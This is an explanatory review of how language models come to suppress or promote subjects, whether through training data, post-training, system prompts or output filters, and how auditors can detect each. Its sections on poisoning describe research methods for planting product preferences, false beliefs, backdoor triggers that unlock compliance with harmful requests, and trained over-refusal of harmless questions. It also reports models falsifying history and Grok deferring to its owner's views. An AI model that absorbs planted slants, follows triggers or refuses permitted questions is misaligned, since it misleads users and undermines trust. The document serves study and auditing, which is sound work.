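# Censorship and promotion of ideas in a language model's weights, and how outsiders can detect them

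## What suppression and promotion mean, and where in an AI service they can sit

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok are built around such models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise news and draft documents. The company that trains a model can, on purpose or by accident, leave it with a tendency to avoid, misdescribe or favour certain subjects. Anyone who copies the model's files also copies this tendency. A chatbot can also avoid or promote a subject because of software or instructions that the company puts around the model. The two can look the same to a user, but behaviour caused by the surrounding software or instructions does not carry over when someone runs the model elsewhere.

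### How a model acquires its tendencies

A model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might follow. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine how it turns input into output. Training sets these weights.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, and training lowers the average penalty over the text. At this stage, nobody specifies what the model should say about any subject. What it learns about a subject depends on what the text includes and leaves out.

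Post-training then shapes how the model responds to users. The developer first trains it on instructions paired with suitable responses, then uses reward training, in which raters compare the model's answers and the kind they prefer is made more probable. If the examples include refusals on some subject, or the raters mark down frank answers about it, the model learns to hold back on that subject. Post-training alters the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the common view of this stage as a removable filter over a neutral core.

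Ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights once training ends. Its answers still vary because the service usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A model may refuse a question three times and answer it twice, so one screenshot is poor evidence of how often it refuses. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and examine.

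### Compared with what?

Suppression is a trained tendency to refuse, omit or falsify content on a subject that the model would otherwise treat normally. Promotion is a trained tendency to bring up or favour a subject, claim, person or product more than the model otherwise would. Both definitions compare the model's behaviour with what it would have been without that training, so an investigator can apply them only after choosing a baseline. Three baselines are in common use, and each has a different flaw.

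The most direct baseline is the same model before post-training, since any difference between the two versions must come from the later stage. But this comparison cannot detect a slant that was already in the pretraining text, and such slants exist. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which even Western models avoided topics prohibited in China when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese. The comparison is also hard to carry out because a model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so when it fails to address a subject, its output may only have drifted off topic.

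Another developer's model is a more convenient baseline. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to study DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It applies the term "local censorship" only to questions that R1 avoids and reference models do not. An existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party shows why the comparison is needed. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, because many asked for something harmful that merely had a Chinese setting. Counting R1's refusals on that set would therefore have mostly measured ordinary safety training.

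However, the reference model may have biases of its own. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models about political figures and treated a point as expected if at least 80% of the models mentioned it. They acknowledge that a mostly Western panel might make non-Western models look more prone to omission than they are. The models reached consensus on at least one alleged crime for 102 of 408 figures born in Asian countries other than China, but for only 9 of 57 born in China. This leaves little to measure omission against for Chinese figures, where it is of most interest. The method also can't detect an omission that every model in the panel shares.

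The remaining option is to keep the same model and vary the subject. The news report *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes a test by Hirundo, a company that sells evaluations and repairs of open-weight models. Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write the same web service many times and changed only the sentence that named the client. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Since everything else stayed constant, the client's name must account for the gap, at least on the one task Hirundo tested.

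Few censored topics have a closely matching harmless one. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers on 646 topics of articles censored in China with its answers on 20 harmless topics, including the death of Queen Elizabeth II and the blockage of the Suez Canal. Those two events received far more news coverage than a local grievance described in a deleted Chinese article, so part of any difference in the answers may reflect how much the model had read about each topic.

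Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be perfectly neutral, though they think neutrality can be a matter of degree. What one culture regards as neutral another regards as biased, the moderate position between two camps is itself a position, and saying nothing tends to favour the stronger side. In their example, a model is asked how much of a budget should go to schools. If it sidesteps the question by stating the current share, 30%, it may appear to endorse that share. Refusals can also be biased, since a model that declines questions from only one side favours the other, even if each refusal looks impartial. Without a perfectly neutral model for comparison, an investigator who reports suppression should state the baseline used, and the finding holds relative to that baseline.

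### Four outward forms and two inner conditions

Users encounter suppression in four forms: the model refuses to answer, omits something that belongs in the answer, states a falsehood, or gives a slanted answer. A slanted answer follows one party's account, and can do so without any false statements. Promotion can also take the form of a slanted answer, or of remarks on a subject that nobody raised.

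Refusals are the easiest form of suppression to count, so they are the usual measure, but in some models they are only a small part of the censorship. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. Only 2.7% of the responses were open refusals, and the other 97.3% were stock passages favourable to China. For example, a reply to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement stated that Taiwan had always been Chinese and predicted reunification under the Communist Party. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports the same pattern across nine open-weight models. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, refused nothing but gave the most slanted answers, so it would have passed a test that counted only refusals.

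In any of these forms, the knowledge is either absent from the weights or present but withheld. Noels and colleagues found that some apparent refusals were statements that the model did not know the person in question, which may well have been true. A single answer rarely shows which is the case, but repeated questioning can. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two open-weight Qwen3 models about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often stated falsehoods but occasionally answered the same question correctly. A model can hardly produce specific, correct facts that its weights do not hold, so even a few detailed correct answers show that the knowledge is present. A hundred failures would not show that it is absent, because another wording might have succeeded.

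R1 writes out its reasoning before the answer, which gives another way to see knowledge that the answer withholds. Qiu and colleagues counted how many of a topic's key words appeared in the reasoning and in the answer. For 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning contained key words and the final answer contained none. This never happened with the 20 harmless topics. Word counts are an imprecise measure, since an answer that paraphrased everything would also score zero, but here the answers were plainly off the subject.

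None of this evidence shows intent. Noels and colleagues use the word "censorship" whether or not anyone intended it, because outsiders usually cannot tell. Hirundo likewise says its study cannot show whether anyone put the security gap in Qwen3-Coder on purpose. A slant may come from instructions to raters, an unbalanced set of examples, or text that censors had cut years before anyone trained a model on it. "Suppression" and "promotion" describe what a model does and how training produced that behavior, so a claim about motive needs other evidence, such as documents or testimony.

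### The layers of a service

The behaviour just described can come from the model's weights or from other parts of a chatbot service. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Many services also search the web and add the retrieved text to the prompt, so one-sided search results can lead an even-handed model to give a one-sided answer. An output filter, which is separate software, may block or delete what the model has written. Some services also have an input filter, which stops a question before the model receives it.

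Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was a conspicuous example of promotion through the system prompt. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it repeatedly brought up the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then talked at length about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

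Outsiders could not verify xAI's explanation, but the circumstances fit it. The behaviour began abruptly, spread to unrelated questions and ended within hours, and a prompt edit can produce this pattern far more easily than retraining can. SpaceDaily reported that Grok told a user its creators had instructed it to address the topic, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence because a model can generate a false one.

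xAI promised to publish its system prompts, and xAI now keeps a public collection of them. Publication helps only if the published text is the text in use. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, the company blamed a prompt again and quoted a line from it. The programmer Simon Willison searched the history of the published prompts for that line, and Willison reported that it was not there.

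Layers can also act together. That same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions, although The Decoder (2025) reported that no official instruction called for this. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, identified itself as xAI's model, and searched for what the company or Musk had said. A trained tendency thus triggered the search, and the retrieved text slanted the answers. xAI changed the prompt at once and said that a fix to the underlying model would follow. An audit between those two changes could have found no problem in the service's answers while the tendency remained in the weights.

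DeepSeek's app works the opposite way: the model answers, and something else removes the answer. When a user asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square in January 2025, the app began to type an account of the massacre, then deleted it and offered to talk about something else (Fortune, 2025). *The answers that disappear* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) reports the same behaviour on 17 November 2026, when DeepSeek was asked whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. A saved copy of the screen shows the model summarising reports of closed accounts and an official campaign against "extreme feminism". Moments later, a one-line refusal replaced the whole answer.

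Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, worked out how this happens by recording the traffic between five Chinese services and the user's browser. They sent 240 queries (80 questions, each in English and two Chinese scripts) and repeated each five times. A service transmits an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. DeepSeek normally ends the stream with a signal that the answer is complete. When an answer was deleted, the stream broke off with a signal named "content_filter", usually after most of the answer had arrived, and the browser then replaced the text. In one case, Qwen's service sent the user's computer a full reply naming Xi Jinping as the leader of China while the screen displayed a security warning.

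Input filtering was more consistent than output filtering. In four of the five services, the input filter blocked the same queries in all five runs. Of the 349 queries that triggered output filtering, only 29 triggered it in every run, presumably because an output filter reacts to the model's wording, which changes from run to run.

Outsiders can run an open-weight model without the company's service, so no company filter affects its answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that Qwen3-8B, tested this way, censored 74% of a set of adversarial prompts about the Chinese Communist Party. Several Qwen models that the same study reached through Alibaba's online interface returned too many errors to be usable, which suggests that the service adds a filter to what the weights already do. A test of a newer model gives more direct evidence about the weights. According to *Measurements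 of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the company Interpretic AI edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, and the number of censored answers to 113 sensitive questions fell from 98 to 4. If changing only the weights removes the behaviour, the weights were producing it. Interpretic publishes the edited model and has not said which model judged the answers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

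Published refusal rates often combine refusals from different layers of a service. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), for example, counts a block by a platform's content review as a refusal by the model. That is reasonable for measuring what users of the service experience, but it would mislead a firm that wanted to know how the model would behave if it downloaded the weights.

### Diagnosing one evasive answer

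Ablove and colleagues recorded an exchange in which a user of DeepSeek's website asked what happened during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that ended in famine. The reply was "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question," followed by a sentence saying that the speaker is an AI assistant designed to be helpful and harmless. The same two sentences appeared 36 times in their DeepSeek data. Which layer of the service produced them?

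A model can learn a stock phrase, so repeated wording doesn't prove that a filter produced a refusal. Noels and colleagues sort refusals into error messages, canned texts that recur word for word, and freely generated ones, and they take the first two kinds as signs of software outside the model. By that rule, a sentence that appears 36 times is canned. The rule fails in this case. Naseh and colleagues ran, on their own hardware, several smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and one of them answered a question about Tiananmen Square with exactly the same two sentences.

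The easiest test is to repeat the question. DeepSeek's input filter blocked its queries in all five of five runs, whereas refusals of this type appeared in three on average. A response that appears in only some runs therefore did not come from the input filter, but it could have come from the output filter, which is just as inconsistent.

If the output filter had acted, the network traffic would have contained part of a real answer followed by the "content_filter" signal. Ablove and colleagues saw neither with these refusals; the refusal was the complete text that the model generated. A filter that replaced the text on DeepSeek's own computers before sending anything might not show up in the traffic, but the variation between runs and the evidence from the smaller models make that unlikely. The traffic also shows whether the service searched the web. If it did, the user can turn search off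 and ask again. If the model still refuses, the refusal does not depend on retrieved text.

That leaves the system prompt and the weights, which questioning through the website can't separate with certainty. A tester can tell them apart by downloading the same version of the model, running it with an empty system prompt and asking the question several more times. If the refusal disappears, DeepSeek's prompt caused it, and if it remains, the tendency is in the weights. Evidence from a related model, R1, favours the weights, since it censored 20 of 30 questions about the Great Leap Forward in tests by Naseh and colleagues. Outsiders can't download and test a closed model this way and, as Lin observes, can't see the boundary between its weights and the filters around them.

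If the downloaded copy describes the famine in correct detail in any run, the model has the knowledge and its refusals withhold it. Asking the same question about a famine in another country tests whether the suppression is specific to China's, which it is if the model answers freely about the other famine. If the model refuses there too, it may be declining questions about mass death in general, a case of over-refusal (declining a harmless request because it resembles one the model was trained to decline).

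## Experiments that add or withhold training text

Companies rarely disclose the text they use for pretraining, so an outsider who finds a slant in a chatbot usually can't trace it to particular documents. Researchers get around this by training their own models with documents on a subject added or removed, and comparing them with a model trained on the unaltered text. This gives them a clear baseline, but their models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so some researchers also look for signs of the same effect in commercial models.

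### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies to argue that governments already influence chatbots by controlling the press. Five of the studies concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department supplies newspapers with scripts. The researchers collected 530,694 articles that followed such scripts and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that carries officially approved news and teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call this material state-coordinated media.

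The first study searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. For each of about 189 million Chinese documents, the researchers counted the five-word sequences it shared with the state articles. They set the threshold for a match at the level where human readers generally suspected copying. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword.

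The documents that match state media outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to one. That ratio somewhat exaggerates how common state media text is, because it includes copies of state articles from anywhere on the web but no copies of Wikipedia pages. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to one. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still have kept most of the copies.

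Unlike CulturaX, the training data of commercial models is not public, so the second study tested whether the models could complete phrases from state-coordinated media. The researchers picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were most distinctive of this media, gave the models the first half of each, and checked whether they produced a near copy of the second half. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web text. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the common ones, so the models probably completed them because the phrases were in the training data, not because their endings were easy to guess.

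### Adding state media to one model

Training a model on a text does not always make its answers reflect the text's point of view, so the third study tested whether state media changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version received scripted news, another received unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date, and a third received ordinary Chinese web pages. The researchers then gave all versions the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 political questions with those of a Llama model that had skipped the Chinese documents, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. A result of 50% would mean no change.

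After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the altered model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80% of the questions put in Chinese. The unscripted news and the web pages also raised the figure, but by less, so some of the shift came from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and the scripted articles added to it. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country". The slant carried over to English too, but most strongly to Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with Simplified Chinese.

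This effect would probably be a different size in commercial models. The state articles came at the end of Llama's pretraining, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. The researchers also used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. The experiment shows that state media can cause a slant, but not how much slant the same articles would cause if a company scattered them through trillions of tokens.

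### Comparing answers across languages

When a question is in Chinese, a model draws more on what it learned from Chinese text. If commercial models have absorbed state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing each answer's original language. They judged the answer originally in Chinese to be more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

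The researchers then repeated the test on four models, using a language model as the judge. The share was higher for Claude Opus (88.2%) than for the smaller Claude Sonnet (68.8%), and higher for GPT-4o (84.0%) than for GPT-3.5 (72.6%). Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with 952 that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and again found the Chinese answers more favourable.

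The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Norway. The national media in such a country probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. The researchers asked about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured the government. In the freest countries, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

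Of the six studies, only the Llama experiment changed the training text, so only it gives direct causal evidence of what such text does. The first two studies establish that state media is present in a public dataset and probably in commercial ones. The Chinese and English audits are also experiments, but they varied the language of the question, so they show only that language changes the answer. State media may not be the reason, since people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English for other reasons. The comparison of 37 countries is correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways besides their press.

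Waight and colleagues tested some of the alternative explanations. When they asked about China and the United States in the languages of the 37 countries, the pattern disappeared, so those languages do not produce more favorable answers about every government. The pattern remained when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. They concede that each study has other possible explanations, and they base their conclusion on how the results of all six studies fit together. There is strong evidence that state media contributes to the slant, but none of the studies shows how much of the gap in a commercial model it accounts for.

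### The same audits on current models

The researchers acknowledge in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority, 2026) that companies had retired essentially all the models in the *Nature* paper by the time it appeared. They therefore repeated the audits on newer models and published the results on a companion website. Its *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

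The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer won 59% of the comparisons about China. Its English answers were already strongly favourable to China, so the Chinese ones had little room to be more so. A comparison between languages can't detect a slant that is equally strong in both, so *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models' answers in the same language and places them all on one scale using the Bradley-Terry model. This method gives each combination of model and language a strength *s*, chosen so that the probability of answer *i* beating answer *j* is as close as possible to *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). By this measure, V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

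*Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also held in the new comparison of countries. However, unlike in the paper, the researchers dropped any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of these questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the DeepSeek result covers a smaller and possibly less sensitive set.

Newer models also completed more of the state-media phrases, but part of this increase may come from a change in the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, because some had commented on the phrase. The older models did not get that instruction.

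### Planting a claim on purpose

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that any government had set out to influence language models. Someone who wanted to influence a model could publish text on the web and wait for developers to collect it. Security researchers call this data poisoning.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poisoned pretraining text still affects a model after it becomes a chatbot. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and wrote 0.1% of that text themselves. In one experiment they planted preferences between products, such as HP printers over Epson ones, and false comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas. They chose 50 pairs of each kind and wrote 50 questions about each pair, using 40 in training and 10 for testing. After ordinary post-training,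 the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts.

This directly demonstrates promotion through pretraining, which affects every user who asks about the subject. But it required 100 million tokens of added text (0.1% of 100 billion), or at least a million for each planted comparison. The test was also lenient. The researchers counted a success if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite, which can happen in a model that would never raise the subject unasked.

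Later work found that some behaviours need far less text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and gave each 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

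Souly and colleagues found the same when they trained existing models to respond to a trigger, one by switching from English to German and another by complying with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. None of these behaviours is an opinion or a claim about the world. A trigger phrase is presumably rare in ordinary text, so little else in the dataset trains the model to respond to it differently, whereas a false account of a well-known event has to compete with every accurate account in the dataset. The figure of 250 documents therefore can't be used to estimate how many it would take to slant a model's view of a politician or a massacre.

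### How firmly a model holds a planted claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of thoroughly planting a false claim in a language model. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, then had a language model turn this into 40,000 documents of many kinds, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chatbot model, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, using the same next-token prediction as pretraining. Developers increasingly update existing models through further pretraining, as *Layer of Truth* (2025) notes, so false text could also enter a commercial model at this stage.

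One of the claims was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, and they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Across 24 false claims, the trained models generally used the claims in other tasks and kept to them when challenged, except when the claim was absurd.

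A system prompt that asserted the same claims worked about as well in ordinary tasks, but the model often abandoned the claims when challenged. This difference could help an auditor who can't see the system prompt work out where a falsehood comes from. A falsehood that a chatbot drops as soon as a user questions it may come from an instruction, while one it maintains through a long argument is more likely to be in the weights. Slocum and colleagues did not test their method for this purpose, and a prompt that also told the model to resist challenges might have the same effect as training.

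They also used probes, simple classifiers trained to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. Ordinary probes classified most of the planted claims as true. Stricter probes, trained on planted claims as well as genuine facts, identified most of the false ones, but failed on every claim about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of five about earlier but recent events.

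The plausibility of the false claim made the largest difference. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The claim still contradicted the other laws of physics. A false detail about an obscure political event would contradict much less of what a model has learned, so an auditor would have fewer ways to expose it.

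When the researchers left both the ordinary web pages and the tag marking synthetic documents out of the training text, the model's answers to unrelated questions included the planted claim. A promoter who wanted to avoid detection would have to prevent this, as the researchers did by including both.

### Leaving a subject out

Much of the research on withholding text comes from developers' concern about dangerous knowledge. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to undo its refusals, so researchers have tried to keep the knowledge out of the training text. A censor could use the same method on history or politics.

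In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) withheld biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They drew up a list of technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them. The strongest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. On the version of the test that makes guessing hardest, the filtered models scored no better than chance on the withheld biology. Filtering did not lower their scores on other subjects.

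The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models still fell short of a model whose pretraining had included the subject. People can usually undo safeguards added in post-training within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, a safeguard of this kind that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, failed quickly even when the new training text came from Wikipedia and had nothing to do with biological threats. The filtered models learned nothing about the withheld subject from the same text. Post-training leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, where a little retraining can make it available again, but a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

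A model trained on filtered text can still answer questions about the missing subject if the prompt supplies the facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed facts about one subject, but the models had still learned from the rest of the text how to read a passage and find an answer in it. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore discuss a subject that its model never learned, provided the search returns something accurate. Models with circuit breaking did poorly on these questions even when the prompt included the abstract.

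Giving a model the missing information can help distinguish suppression from ignorance. Suppose a model gives no accurate information about a massacre. If it summarises a reliable account well after the user pastes one in, it may not have learned the facts in training. If it still refuses or changes the story, ignorance can't fully explain its behaviour. A good summary is less conclusive, since a model that has learned the facts but avoids stating them might also summarise someone else's text.

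O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology documents to try to make the gap in the models' knowledge harder to fill. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the withheld subject. They suspect that the documents, which they had rewritten one at a time, didn't form a coherent false picture. Slocum and colleagues based each set of documents on a single description of a false world, which may be why their models adopted the false claims.

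### How completely can a filter remove a subject?

Removing whole documents misses facts that other documents mention in passing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early model that learned some French from scraps of it in English training pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. In one version, they left the medical words in the text but did not train the model to predict them. In another, they replaced the words with a blank marker.

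The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, replacing the tokens left the model as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other sciences. They were also ten times as resistant to retraining as a model that had learned medicine and then undergone "unlearning", later training meant to remove knowledge.

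Subjects also overlap. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and compared two filters. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology. The strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, because they contain some biology. A strict filter therefore removes knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. The paper proposes confining what the model learns about biology to particular weights, and reports that this removes biology while losing less knowledge of other subjects than either filter does.

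Two papers from the autumn of 2026 examine how long such gaps last. *DETER* (2026) actively suppressed medical material during pretraining instead of leaving it out, and found that the resulting models needed substantially more retraining to recover than filtered models did. The suppression also weakened medical knowledge beyond the targeted documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made a model's predictions about viruses worse. Further training on the withheld data closed the gap completely, while fine-tuning (shorter additional training) on a mixture of viral and other data closed only part of it, so the permanence of an omission depends heavily on whether someone still has the missing data.

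The speed at which a model learns a subject may not reliably show whether it knew the subject before. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that if a developer removes every document in a harmful set D, and the remaining text is independent of that set, the trained weights θ contain no information about it (I(D; θ) = 0). The model may still learn the subject easily later, because related text may have prepared it well. The paper also describes a change to some of the weights that slowed a model's relearning without altering its outputs or removing any data, so slow relearning is weak evidence that the knowledge was never there.

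### Gaps that no developer chose

In all these experiments, someone decided what to leave out, but press censorship can have a similar effect without any decision by the developer. When a government forbids newspapers to criticise it, or has posts deleted, much of the critical text never reaches the web or disappears before a crawler can copy it. A developer who collects everything available in that language and filters nothing still gets a one-sided dataset. An auditor would find no list of blocked terms, and the dataset would contain only the text that survived.

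Official text remains easy to collect. According to a summary by Lantern, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) searched Common Crawl for 326 websites of the Chinese government and state media and found content from 325. Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets often leave their articles free to read, while independent newspapers in democracies increasingly charge readers or sue AI companies for using their work. Training data can therefore shift towards the state's version of events even without censorship.

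Ahmed and colleagues also tested seven Western models with identical questions in Simplified Chinese and in Traditional Chinese, which is standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. On at least one measure, every model's answers in Simplified Chinese were closer to censored text or less opinionated. The bias depends on the language of the question, so it also affects Chinese speakers abroad. But the communities that use the two scripts have different politics, so some of the difference would probably exist without censorship. No experiment described here isolates the effect of the missing text. Waight and colleagues added state media to a model's training text but did not test the effect of removing criticism.

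Gaps of this kind probably differ from those that O'Brien and colleagues created, because their filter covered an entire dataset, whereas a government mostly controls what people publish under its own laws and in its own language. Accounts of the Tiananmen massacre are plentiful in English, and a model trained on both languages can learn the facts from them. Asking the question again in another language is therefore an easy first test. It works less well for a local protest that only people in the country wrote about, because once the censors have deleted those posts, a model may have no other text to learn from.

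## Experiments with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct edits to the weights

Pretraining covers trillions of tokens, but in post-training a developer can use about ten thousand example conversations to change how a model responds. A few altered examples therefore make up a much larger share of post-training than a few planted documents do of pretraining. Post-training also teaches a model what kind of answer to give to each kind of question, so it can make the model evade a subject it knows well.

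### Altered example answers

When developers fine-tune a model on example answers, they usually give it a question and train it to predict only the answer. Each example makes similar answers more probable after similar questions.

Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, planted both brand promotion and over-refusal this way. They started with 52,000 instructions answered by GPT-4 and replaced between 1% and 10% of the answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the replacements after being told either to mention McDonald's or to explain why it could not answer. The training set kept the original questions but left out these added directions, so each altered example looked like an ordinary exchange. They then fine-tuned models from OPT, an early open-weight family, with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights, and tested them on about 15,000 human-written questions and instructions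 from a separate dataset.

The models mentioned McDonald's more often when more of their training answers had been altered, and larger models were more susceptible. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one model put McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo. Another answer gave "McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain" as an example of an unpopular opinion, so the training had taught the model to mention the brand but not necessarily to praise it. An invented brand, Snake Emporium, affected the answers even more than McDonald's did. Models trained to refuse too often turned down harmless questions with plausible excuses. One would not say which US state grows the most pineapples, claiming that it had no access to real-time information.

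Shu and colleagues found no significant drop in the altered models' scores on standard tests, which suggests that such tests would miss the tampering. Their general-knowledge test is weak evidence for this. The unaltered model scored 25.4% on four-option questions, about what guessing would give, so its score had little room to fall.

Their over-refusal experiment also differs from censorship, because the altered examples covered many subjects and the models learned to refuse in general, whereas a censor would want to confine the refusals to one subject. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that adding 10 altered examples to 1,000 ordinary ones can plant a narrowly confined behaviour, although the researchers tied it to a type of task and not to a subject. The altered examples all came from one task, such as writing a poem from a title, and each included a chosen item,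 such as a year or a country.

The researchers tried 16 versions of this on each of 12 open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion weights. On average, the planted item turned up in 38.8% of the poems, and for 11 of the 12 models the most effective version exceeded 70%. It turned up in unrelated tasks only about 0.5% of the time, so an auditor who never asked for a poem would probably have missed it. Scores on standard tests changed by one percentage point on average. These newer models score much better than guessing, so here the tests did fail to detect the tampering.

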